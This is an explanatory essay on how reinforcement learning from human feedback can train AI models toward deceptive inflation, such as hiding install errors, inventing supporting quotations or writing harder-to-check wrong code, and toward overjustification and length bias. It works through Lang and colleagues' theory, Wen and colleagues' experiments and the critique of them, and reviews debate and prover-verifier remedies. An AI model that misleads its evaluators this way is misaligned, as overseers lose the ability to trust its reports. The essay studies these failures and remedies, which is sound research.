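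An example with four actions, given invented values of 10, −100, 5 and 4, shows this more starkly. The evaluator can't tell the first action from the second or the third from the fourth, and considers both actions in each pair equally likely. The best action therefore looks worth −45, because it might be the catastrophic one, while the third and fourth both look worth 4.5. In the version by Lang and colleagues, the fourth action occasionally turns into the catastrophic one, which breaks the tie in favour of the third. The third action is slightly better than it looks but provides only half the value of the best one. An evaluator who audited the agent and found its work better than expected could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

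The agent may also accept a lower return to reveal something it didn't achieve. In another example by Lang and colleagues, each run begins at random in a good, bad or neutral state, and the good and bad states look alike. From the good state, the agent can go straight to the neutral state or pass through the bad one first. A run that goes straight to neutral could have begun in the good or the bad state, but only a run that began in the good state can take the detour.

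Suppose that the good state is worth 10, the bad one −1 and the neutral one 0, that each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, and that the evaluator thinks an ambiguous run is equally likely to have begun in the good state or the bad one. Going straight to neutral from the good state is worth 10 but looks worth 4.5 to the evaluator. The detour is worth 9.1 and looks worth 9.1, because it shows the evaluator that the agent began in the good state. Training therefore selects the detour, even though it is worth 0.9 less.

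### Simulations with a synthetic evaluator

Lang and colleagues checked the NumPy and CUDA predictions in small simulations, using a synthetic evaluator with fixed beliefs instead of human judges. A program calculated the evaluator's exact choice rates, and the learner fitted a reward to these rates using all 28 pairs of distinct runs. Value iteration, an exact planning method, then found the policy with the highest learned reward. They repeated the training ten times for each case and got the same policy every time.

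The table compares the learned policy with the best one in each of the four cases where the learner assumed that the evaluator saw everything. The errors and faults come from their results, and the changes in J and J_obs follow from their formulas.

| Case | Learned policy | Change in J | Rise in average E+ | Fall in average E- | Change in J_obs | Faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
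| CUDA, 50% success, suspicion 0.5 | Try it and hide errors | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | +1 | Deceptive inflation |
| CUDA, 10% success, suspicion 0.9 | Try it with normal logging | −3.5 | 0 | 5.4 | +1.9 | Overjustification |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.9 | Stop | −2 | 4.5 | 0.25 | +2.75 | Both |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.1 | Install verbosely | −0.5 | 0 | 2.25 | +1.75 | Overjustification |

A second set of runs kept the success probability at 0.5 and varied the evaluator's belief and the penalty for hiding errors or for verbose output. The CUDA agent switched policies exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy agent did too, except in four settings where it chose verbose installation although the formula predicted stopping.

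Lang et al. don't explain these exceptions. One possible reason is that the simulated learner calculated each run's return by adding up rewards for its states, whereas the theory lets the learner give each run any return. Some apparent returns can't be written as such a sum, so the fitted rewards can only approximate them.

Emmons described to Filan the hope that an agent might learn to do the good part of a run without the part that people dislike but that shows them the good part happened. To do this, the agent would work out which states people value instead of merely ranking whole runs. The learner in the simulations did fit rewards to individual states, but it still chose verbose installation for the distrustful user. Learning about states doesn't seem to be enough if the learner is wrong about what the user saw.

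The simulations confirm that this kind of learner behaves as the algebra describes. They don't show what real people infer from a silent log or how often a real agent faces such a choice, because the researchers set both by hand.

### Does the definition count too much?

The NumPy agent with the trusting user is a hard case for the definition of overjustification. It doesn't install NumPy or prove anything to the user, yet Lang and colleagues classify it in their results as showing both deceptive inflation and overjustification. In the appendix, they call the same behaviour deceptive inflation and don't mention overjustification.

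The double verdict follows from the definitions. A user with a trust of 0.9 slightly undervalues a quiet success, valuing it at 4.5 instead of 5. Since half of all installations succeed, the best policy has an average E- of 0.25. An agent that stops has no successes to undervalue, so its average E- is zero. Its J is also lower, so it meets both conditions for overjustification. But E- has fallen only because the agent no longer does the work that the user was undervaluing.

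If the term is meant to pick out agents that sacrifice results in order to look as good as they are, the definition is too broad. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that at least one of the faults is present, and deceptive inflation clearly is. But anyone who used the definition to count how often training leads to overjustification would get too high a number, because the count would include a lazy agent with a trusting evaluator.

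Filan suggested replacing the yes-or-no verdict on deceptive inflation with a measure of how much an agent inflates. The same approach helps here. Rearranging the identity for the two policies gives

change in J_obs = change in J + rise in average E+ + fall in average E-

For the agent that stops, the fall in E- contributes only 0.25, too little to offset the loss of 2 in J. Training selected this policy because E+ rose by 4.5. For the verbose agent, the fall in E- contributes 2.25 against a loss of 0.5 in J, and for the agent that openly tries CUDA, it contributes 5.4 against a loss of 3.5. In both cases, the fall in E- is enough to explain why training selected the worse policy.

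A stricter definition could therefore require the fall in average E- to be larger than the loss in J. That would exclude the agent that stops and keep the verbose one. It would also keep the agent that avoids the best of four actions because that action looks like a catastrophe, although this agent provides no evidence of good work. Whether to call such avoidance overjustification is partly a matter of taste. It has the same cause as the verbose log. The evaluator would underrate the best policy, so training steers the agent away from it.

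### Can the evaluator's beliefs catch up?

In all of these examples, the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while the agent changes. A sensible user would presumably learn what the agent does and adjust their trust. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it and its environment, then every policy looks exactly as good as it is (J_obs equals J). This holds even if the evaluator observes nothing, because they can calculate the policy's expected return without a log.

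In the NumPy example, such a user would know that silence from the quiet agent always means success, and would value its policy at 2. They would value the policy of the agent that stops at 0, knowing that its silence means nothing was installed. Verbose installation would remain at 1.5, so the user would correctly rate the quiet agent's policy as the best.

Lang et al. call these assumptions unrealistic. The assumptions also don't fit the usual training procedure. This user values the same silent log at 5 when it comes from one agent and at 0 when it comes from another, but a reward model fitted to the choices of a user with one fixed level of trust gives a silent log only one value.

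A developer could try to approximate the ideal by training in rounds. After each round, the user would study the new agent and adjust their trust, and the developer would then collect new comparisons and train again. Filan described the difficulty as finding an equilibrium, where the evaluator's beliefs produce an agent that matches them. A robot would overjustify if he believed it had an 80 per cent chance of being deceptive, but it would deceive him if he believed the chance was 1 per cent.

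In the NumPy example, this process could end with the verbose agent. Suppose it begins with an agent that installs quietly and a user who knows this, so that trust is 1. Stopping looks worth 5 and quiet installation 2, so the next round produces an agent that stops. When the user finds out, their trust falls to 0, and the round after that produces the verbose agent. This agent never leaves a silent log, because its successes produce detailed output and its failures produce error messages. The user therefore never sees evidence against their distrust of silence, and the process settles there.

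The other two policies are unstable, as is any mixture of the three. Lang and colleagues don't state this result, which is an inference from the figures, but it suggests that overjustification doesn't require the evaluator to be wrong about the agent they have. The verbose agent's user has no false belief about any run they see, but they would misread a silent success if one occurred, and that is enough to keep the agent verbose.

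The evaluator might instead choose their beliefs to influence training. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had considered this idea, which they called "strategically choosing B", where B is the rule that maps the evaluator's observations to beliefs. He said that if people are too paranoid, the robot has to keep showing them that it isn't destroying the house. If they aren't paranoid enough, it might learn that they want the house destroyed.

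How much suspicion helps depends on the task. When CUDA installs half of the time, a suspicion above 5/6 produces the right agent, so the user should stay that suspicious even though that agent never hides anything. When CUDA installs only 10% of the time, high suspicion merely replaces the agent that hides errors with one that tries CUDA without hiding them. In the NumPy example, the best the user can do is accept verbose logs.

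Filan also pointed out that people rate an agent before its training has finished, so it may be rational for their beliefs not to match the final agent exactly.

In later theoretical work, the human has a more active part. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the agent sees everything, while the human sees only a log and chooses between runs. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which a human and an AI assistant each receive their own observations and can both act, in turn or at the same time, and it considers each player's best response to the other's policy. Emmons had told Filan that he was working on such games to find out what incentives an agent would have if its goals perfectly matched the human's, and whether it might still deceive people or tamper with sensors.

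The human's actions in these games can depend on everything they have observed and done so far. In such a game, the NumPy user could try to import the library and see whether it works, instead of guessing what a silent log means.

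## When evaluators cannot check an explained answer

Unlike the NumPy user, someone who asks a chatbot a question often has no test to run. They can see the whole answer and the reasons given for it, but they may not be able to tell whether the answer is true, whether it omits something important, or whether the reasons support it. Chatbots over-explain mostly in answers of this kind, so we need to know whether an argument about hidden actions still applies.

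### From hidden actions to limited checking

Filan asked Emmons whether partial observation could also stand for a failure of reasoning, where people see everything but can't work out what it means. Emmons said that this idea had motivated all the authors. He gave the example of a chess program that can examine ten times as many positions as its human opponent. The value of a position that only the program has examined is like a variable that only the program can see. He added that he and his coauthors say nothing precise about this in the paper.

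We can extend this to factual questions by treating the fact as hidden when a reader doesn't know whether an answer is right. The same text could appear whether the answer is true or false, and the reader gives each case a probability. As with the silent log, the apparent return is the average of the returns in the two cases, weighted by those probabilities.

A mathematical proof is harder to describe this way. If every line is on the page, the proof is either valid in every possible world or valid in none. A perfect reasoner would therefore have no doubt about whether it is valid, but real readers do.

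Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cover this case by changing what the evaluator has beliefs about. They think it unrealistic that people form probabilities over entire courses of events, and assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a proof is correct. Each feature has a strength, meaning how far it is present, and a value to the person. In the notation used so far,

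G = sum of (actual strength × value)

G_obs = sum of (believed strength × value)

The believed strengths can differ from the actual ones even when the evaluator sees everything. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who isn't competent to judge an attempted proof.

Most of the argument for overjustification still holds with apparent return defined this way, because G_obs − G equals E+ minus E- whether the evaluator missed a page or misunderstood it. This is an inference from the algebra, since Lang and Forré mainly study how to recover people's values from mistaken feedback.

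Some premises are less secure, though. The derivation assumes that the same events always leave the same impression, but a hurried reader may catch an error one day and miss it the next. More importantly, Lang and colleagues leave out agents that report on their own work. A chatbot writes its own explanation and can give equally detailed reasons for a right answer and a wrong one, so a long explanation, unlike the long NumPy log, may only look like proof.

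### Four answers to one question

Consider the question "Which is farther north, Rome or New York City?" New York is a tempting guess because its winters are colder, but the right answer is Rome. Here are four possible replies:

- Useful explanation: "Rome. It is at about 41.9 degrees north, and New York is at about 40.7. New York's colder winters make it seem farther north."
- Costly proof: "Rome. The Colosseum is at 41.89 degrees north and St Peter's Basilica is at 41.90. Times Square is at 40.76 and the Empire State Building is at 40.75. Even the northern edge of the Bronx, at about 40.9, is south of both Roman landmarks. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so the centre of Rome is about 130 kilometres farther north. To check this, open an online map, click on each city and compare the first coordinates."
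- Padding: "Rome. This is an interesting question, because both are among the best-known cities in the world, with long histories and millions of visitors a year. When comparing how far north two cities are, it is important to consider their locations carefully. Taking location into account, Rome is the city that is farther north."
- Persuasive wrong answer: "New York City. January nights there average below freezing and snow is common, whereas snow is rare in Rome and palm trees grow outdoors. Temperatures fall as you move away from the equator, so the colder city is the more northerly one."

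Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 to the reader and a wrong one 0. Reading the useful explanation subtracts 0.5 from that value, reading the wrong answer subtracts 1, and reading each of the long replies subtracts 2. The table also includes invented figures for the reader's confidence, after reading, that the answer is correct.

| Answer | Reader's confidence | True return | Apparent return | E+ | E- |
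| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful explanation | 70% | 9.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Costly proof | 95% | 8 | 7.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Padding | 70% | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Persuasive wrong answer | 80% | −1 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

The useful explanation is best for the reader but looks only third best. The costly proof is overjustification because, compared with the useful explanation, it lowers E- by 2.5 and the true return by 1.5. Padding also lowers the true return by 1.5 but corrects no error, so it only wastes time, and this reader would not reward it. The wrong answer is deceptive inflation. Like the agent that skips NumPy, it also meets the original definition of overjustification but not the stricter one, since E- falls by only 3 while the true return falls by 10.5.

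These judgments depend on the reader as much as on the text. For a geographer who already knows the latitudes, the laborious proof corrects no error and is just more padding.

To tell the four apart in an experiment, a researcher would first have to establish, independently of the readers, which answers are correct. Different groups of readers could then see the short and long versions and rate how likely each answer is to be correct. The researcher would also need to measure the reading burden, for instance by timing readers or asking which version they prefer.

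Testing the same style of explanation on wrong answers is also important, because readers can mistake padding for evidence. If the padding in the example raised the reader's confidence from 70 to 85 per cent, it would halve E- and count as overjustification under the original definition, even though it provides no evidence. Good evidence should raise confidence in right answers more than in wrong ones, whereas padding should raise both by about the same amount.

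### Longer explanations make readers more confident

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran an experiment close to this design. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a language model's explanation of its answer, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, two older models, each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the range of the models' confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right 55 per cent of the time, PaLM2 50 per cent and GPT-4o 63 per cent.

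In one experiment, 122 participants saw the models' default explanations. In another, 179 participants saw nine versions, which combined three lengths with three degrees of expressed certainty. People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers fixed the model's answer before asking for an explanation, so a longer explanation could not have improved the answer.

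This combination can produce overjustification and deceptive inflation together. Suppose a model is right 55 per cent of the time, and longer explanations raise readers' confidence by 10 percentage points on every question. If we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, average E- falls by 0.055 because readers doubt the right answers less, and average E+ rises by 0.045 because they believe the wrong ones more. If readers would rather not read the extra text, J falls too, and the policy meets the definition of overjustification. It also meets the definition of deceptive inflation, as long as readers dislike the extra text less than they like the added confidence.

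Tone can affect readers similarly. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write responses that varied in assertiveness and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were more likely to overlook factual errors in assertive responses.

One possible reason length has this effect is the effort heuristic, a tendency to treat the effort put into something as a sign of its quality. Justin Kruger and colleagues described it in 2004 after finding that people rated a poem more highly if they thought the poet had spent longer on it. Readers may apply the same rule to explanations, especially those they can't check. The rule may have been sensible for text by human authors, who find it tiring to justify at length something they haven't looked into, but a language model can produce a long justification without that effort.

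The experiment on explanation length does not test the effort heuristic, and other explanations are possible. Longer texts often contain more evidence, and readers may associate detail with expertise rather than effort. A researcher could test the heuristic by telling some readers that the model wrote the explanation in a few seconds. If their extra confidence remained, the effort heuristic would be a poor explanation for it.

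### Explanations can help or mislead a fact-checker

The confidence that explanations give people matters less if explanations also make them better at judging. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true. Some had no help, and others saw retrieved passages, a language model's explanation, or both. Another group saw a "contrastive" explanation, which argued both that the claim was true and that it was false. The model's explanations helped people when the explanations were right, but misled them when the explanations were wrong and convincing.

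People without help reported low confidence, which was appropriate because they were mostly guessing. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's average confidence was generally above 0.6 whether they judged correctly or wrongly. In both cases, they were less confident with either kind of model explanation than with retrieved passages. Readers may therefore trust a passage from a source more than a fluent explanation.

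Taking longer did not reliably help either. The correlation between time and accuracy was 0.10 overall. With the model's explanation alone, it was −0.54, so slower judgments tended to be less accurate. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* describes all these correlations as weak, which seems wrong for −0.54. People may slow down when they struggle with a claim, so the figure doesn't show that careful reading does harm. But it gives no reason to expect that extra time would make up for a lack of knowledge.

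### What training on hurried judgments did

These experiments show how people respond to explanations, but not whether training for approval makes models exploit those responses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing people's judgments of the same small models before and after RLHF.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on human judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs. Its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which stood in for the few simple tests that people tended to write.

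The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Another 10, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct, and any rating above 50 per cent counted as approval. They earned more for correct judgments.

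| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely increased. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judging a choice between two answers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The evaluators still put in as much effort. They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540).

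The false-positive rates show that people accepted more wrong answers, which is deceptive inflation. Overjustification would require a fall in false negatives, which we can estimate from the other figures. The approval rate minus accuracy equals the share of all answers that are false positives minus the share that are false negatives, and the evaluators' error rate is the sum of the two shares. If accuracy stayed the same, the change in the false-negative share is the rise in the error rate minus the rise in approval, all divided by two.

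This gives a rise of 4.8 percentage points for the task-specific reward, a fall of 1 point for the general reward, and almost no change for the programs. The small increase in accuracy would raise these numbers slightly. So the evaluators did not become noticeably better at recognising correct answers, and almost all of the extra approval went to wrong ones.

The trained model's arguments could look well supported. For a passage about open-access publishing, the model backed its answer with invented quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator approved the answer because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Models also invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, their arguments were more consistent and the fallacies were harder to spot.

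In the programming task, training had nearly the opposite effect. The trained model's incorrect programs were less readable, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, so people relied more on running their own tests. One such program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's. The initial model's clearer program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easy to locate. Training on approval favours whatever gets past evaluators' checks, which for code meant explaining less rather than more.

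### How much of this came from the training set-up?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed this study's code and argue that major bugs may explain many of its findings. The training code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482, so the model usually could not have known the right answer. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the training with the general reward, their models answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

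They then gave the full passages to both models, switched to a newer model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but removed the passages. Accuracy was considerably lower without them, but training still didn't reduce it while raising the reward. So the choice of model or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference.

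Wen and colleagues responded that training software often cuts long inputs, and that withholding the passage represents people who don't have time to read it. This is a reasonable way to model a hurried evaluator, and close to the partial observation that Lang and colleagues study. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the agent sees everything and gives up some true return to look better, whereas Wen and colleagues' model had little chance of answering correctly.

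Chandna and colleagues retrained models in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human experiment. The human results therefore still show that people short of time will accept persuasive wrong answers even with the passage in front of them, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The original study also suggests that what the reward measures is important, since the models Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often.

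### Trusting an answer and preferring it

RLHF usually learns from people's choices between two answers. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, people instead judged whether an answer was correct. These judgments can differ, since a reader may trust the longer proof about Rome more than the useful explanation but still prefer the explanation because it is shorter.

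In the example, the reader would choose the proof as long as reading it subtracts less than 3, because the reader's extra confidence is worth 2.5 and the useful explanation already subtracts 0.5. But the proof is actually worse whenever reading it subtracts more than 0.5. Training on this reader's choices would therefore favour overjustification for any reading burden between 0.5 and 3. Above 3, the reader would correctly choose the shorter answer.

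The evaluator's job affects where that limit lies. An evaluator who earns a bonus for catching errors has a reason to want proof, and has to read the whole answer anyway. An ordinary user may only want to know which city is farther north. If the evaluator's choices are used to train a model for that user, they may not account for most of the user's effort in reading. The model will then provide more proof than its users want, even if the evaluators answer honestly and judge correctness without error.

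To show overjustification in explained answers, an experiment would have to find that evaluators choose a longer answer because it removes their doubts about a true claim, and that the people who use the answer would be better off without the extra text. None of these experiments measured both. Evaluators might also choose the longer answer because they prefer long answers in general, or because it agrees with their opinions.

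### Training for answers that people can check

Better explanations could reduce doubt about right answers without making wrong ones more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues found that even a change of wording helps. They compared people's confidence with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. When they matched the certainty an explanation expressed to the model's internal confidence, people made more accurate estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matching can also lower E+, because an explanation may then admit uncertainty.

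Another approach is to show the evaluator the case against an answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read in full. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent without the debate. Persuasiveness was less of a problem here because each model faced an opponent that could win by exposing its errors.

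Prover–verifier games train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using grade-school maths problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier accepted. The researchers then trained the verifier again on the new solutions and repeated the process.

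During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training only for correct answers could make solutions harder for people to follow.

The sneaky prover provides the test on wrong answers that the padding example showed was needed. If a wrong solution can sound as confident or as detailed as a right one, the verifier learns not to rely on confidence or detail. The helpful prover then has to use things a wrong solution can't easily copy, such as a step the verifier can check. This partly restores what made the NumPy log convincing. But the method needs problems with known answers, at least during training, and most questions people ask chatbots don't come with them.

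Kirchner and colleagues also found that models trained to write checkable solutions were less accurate than models trained only for correctness, and called this loss a "legibility tax". A model trained for checkable solutions can meet the definition of overjustification when compared with one trained only for correctness, because people reject fewer of its correct answers and it gets fewer answers right. Whether that is a fault again depends on what J includes, since a reader deciding whether to act on a solution may benefit more from one they can check than from one that is slightly more likely to be right.

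## Length bias: when reward models pay for more text

Length bias is a preference for longer outputs beyond what their quality warrants. It can occur in the people who compare answers or in the reward model fitted to their choices. An evaluator with this bias may choose the longer of two answers even when the shorter one leaves no doubts to resolve. If length bias is common, many over-long answers have a simpler cause than overjustification.

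Discussions of length bias tend to mix up three claims. The mildest is that longer answers are often better because they cover more of what the reader wanted to know. The second is that evaluators would usually pick the longer of two equally good answers. The third is that reward models amplify whatever preference for length the evaluators have. Any of these can be true without the others. If only the first were true, training models to write longer answers would mostly improve their answers.

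### How a reward model learns length as a shortcut

The overjustification theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, but a real reward model has to score answers that nobody compared. It can score them using any feature that correlated with people's choices.

Suppose the longer answer in a pair often contains a useful fact that the shorter one lacks, and evaluators choose it for that fact. A reward model can learn to detect length more easily than it can learn which facts are useful. If it learns only to detect length, it will still predict most of these choices correctly, but it will also give a high score to a long answer that contains no additional facts.

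The learned reward has diverged from apparent return, so training on it no longer maximizes J_obs, even though no evaluator in this example has a length bias or underrates an answer. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help much. The developer would need pairs in which the longer answer adds nothing and people prefer the shorter one.

### How far a small bonus moves the policy

A mild preference for length can have a large effect after training. Suppose evaluators choose an answer that is 100 tokens longer in 60 per cent of comparisons with an equally good shorter one. A reward model that fits these choices with the sigmoid formula and β = 1 gives the longer answer a bonus of

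ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.405

If the bonus grows in proportion to length, each token earns b = 0.00405.

With the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy follows the formula that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues restate in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026):

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(reward/λ)

Let L be the length of an answer, and suppose that before training the lengths of answers to a given prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of length L is then proportional to e^(−(L − μ)²/(2σ²)). Training multiplies this by e^(bL/λ). Adding the exponents and completing the square gives

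−(L − μ)²/(2σ²) + bL/λ = −(L − μ − σ²b/λ)²/(2σ²) + constant

This is another normal distribution with the same spread, but its mean is higher by σ²b/λ. With a standard deviation of 100 tokens and λ at 0.2, the increase is

100² × 0.00405 / 0.2 ≈ 203 tokens

If the starting model averaged 300 tokens, the trained one would average about 503, a length the starting model exceeds only about 2 per cent of the time. So a preference that decides only six comparisons in ten can make a rare length typical. Halving λ would double the increase to about 405 tokens, while halving the standard deviation instead would cut it to about 51.

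The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The bonus never levels off. An answer 500 tokens longer would win about 88 per cent of comparisons, which seems unlikely for evaluators who have to read it.
- The rest of the reward doesn't depend on length. If long answers tended to lose reward by straying from the question, the increase would be smaller.
- Lengths follow a normal distribution. This allows impossible negative lengths, but they hardly matter when the mean is three standard deviations above zero.
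- Training reaches the optimum. Real training usually stops earlier.

Here the reward model copies the evaluators' preference exactly, so the large increase can happen without the model exaggerating that preference. We can't tell from the 60 per cent figure why people chose the longer answer. They may have wanted more text, in which case the trained policy gives them what they want. They may have doubted the short answer even though it was correct, and trusted the longer one more for that reason, in which case the result could be overjustification. Or they may pick longer answers out of habit.

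An experimenter could separate doubt about correctness from the other causes by telling evaluators that both answers are correct and repeating the comparison. If evaluators then chose the longer answer only 50 per cent of the time, doubt probably caused the preference. If they still chose it 60 per cent of the time, they were not using the extra text as proof of correctness.

### What Singhal and colleagues found in 2023

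Earlier researchers had noticed that RLHF made outputs longer but mostly treated it as a side effect of the training algorithm PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters from the Llama family in three settings:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons by human judges of long answers to general questions.
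- Stack has pairs of answers to technical questions from the StackExchange websites. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one, and the researchers used 100,000 pairs.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, following instructions meant to make one better than the other, so no person made the choice.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped outputs into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Apart from the effect of small length differences within a band, any gain there must come from something other than length.

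They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that depended only on length. The reward was highest at a target length and fell as outputs got shorter or longer. For comparison, they also sampled eight outputs from the starting model and kept the longest. Simulated judges based on OpenAI's models then compared each method's outputs with ordinary outputs from the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
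| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight outputs | 48% | 57% | 52% |

In the WebGPT setting, almost all of the reward gain came from longer outputs. Length accounted for a smaller share of the gain on Stack, perhaps because outputs there were already close to the length limit before training. In all three settings, models trained with a length-only reward did about as well with the simulated judges as models trained with the reward learned from preferences.

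The WebGPT results suggest that the judges were responding to more than length. Outputs trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of comparisons, while the longest of eight sampled outputs averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its outputs by making them more descriptive. When they removed the penalty in the RLCD setting, the length-only policy's outputs grew from 98 to 163 tokens and its win rate fell from 64 to 51 per cent.

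This gives some support to the claim that longer answers are often better. Models pushed modestly towards length, with a limit on how strange their text could become, produced answers that judges preferred. But the judges were also language models and may have had their own length bias, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

### Trying to remove the length increase

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop the increase by tripling the weight of the KL penalty, leaving out overlong outputs, subtracting a length penalty from the reward, and rescaling the rewards. On WebGPT, the methods that worked cut the average length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, still above the starting model's 100. On Stack, lengths barely changed. Several runs with a length penalty or without long outputs failed because the reward never rose.

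Changes to the reward model's training data had more varied effects. In the original data, people chose the longer answer 55.7 per cent of the time for WebGPT, 59.6 per cent for Stack and 63.1 per cent for RLCD. These imbalances are modest, but the correlations between length and learned reward among outputs for the same prompt were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The percentages and correlations aren't directly comparable, so the contrast alone doesn't prove that the reward models exaggerated the preference for length.

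One remedy was to discard comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where outputs averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat those from ordinary PPO in 57 per cent of comparisons. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy on held-out choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

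To find out why reward models favor length, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model predicted each training comparison. Most predictions stayed close to 50/50, which suggests the model learned little from those comparisons. Its confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, and its confident mistakes were mostly cases where people had chosen the shorter one. This fits the shortcut explanation, in which a few easy comparisons can teach the reward model to rely on length when it is hard to learn what makes an answer good.

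PPO didn't make outputs longer when the reward model was trained to recognize harmless answers. That model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and a short refusal is often the safest response. DPO lengthened outputs in all three main settings, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, for example.

### Separating length from quality

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried to keep length bias out of their main reward model by training a second one to capture it. They trained the two together, using their combined score to predict people's choices. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The second had 560 million, learned at a higher rate and received inputs with random noise that obscured their meaning, so that it would tend to pick up simple patterns such as length. After training, they discarded the second model and used only the main one to reward the policy.

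Starting from Alpaca, ordinary PPO raised the average output length from 513 to 689 on one dataset of human preferences. With the new reward model, it rose only to 586. These figures are probably in characters, since the researchers capped outputs at 512 tokens. Human judges preferred the policy trained with the new reward model to the ordinary one in about 57 per cent of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

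Shen and colleagues say that their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it, and that their human evaluation used only a limited sample. The method also doesn't train the small model to learn length specifically. The model may have learned other simple patterns too, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to removing length bias.

They also ran a small experiment on summaries with and without the KL penalty. The summaries averaged 51 in length with the penalty and 220 without it. Brevity is part of the task in summarization, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries in 58 per cent of comparisons.

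### Do people share the preference?

The 2023 experiments show a strong link between length and reward, but they don't show whether people rated the longer answers as highly as the reward models scored them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human and reward model preferences directly. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, they collected human judgments on 100 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair.

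Four reward models and three language-model judges evaluated the same pairs. They chose the longer version about 60 per cent of the time, and length was one of the features on which the model judges differed most from people. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in about 39 per cent of cases.

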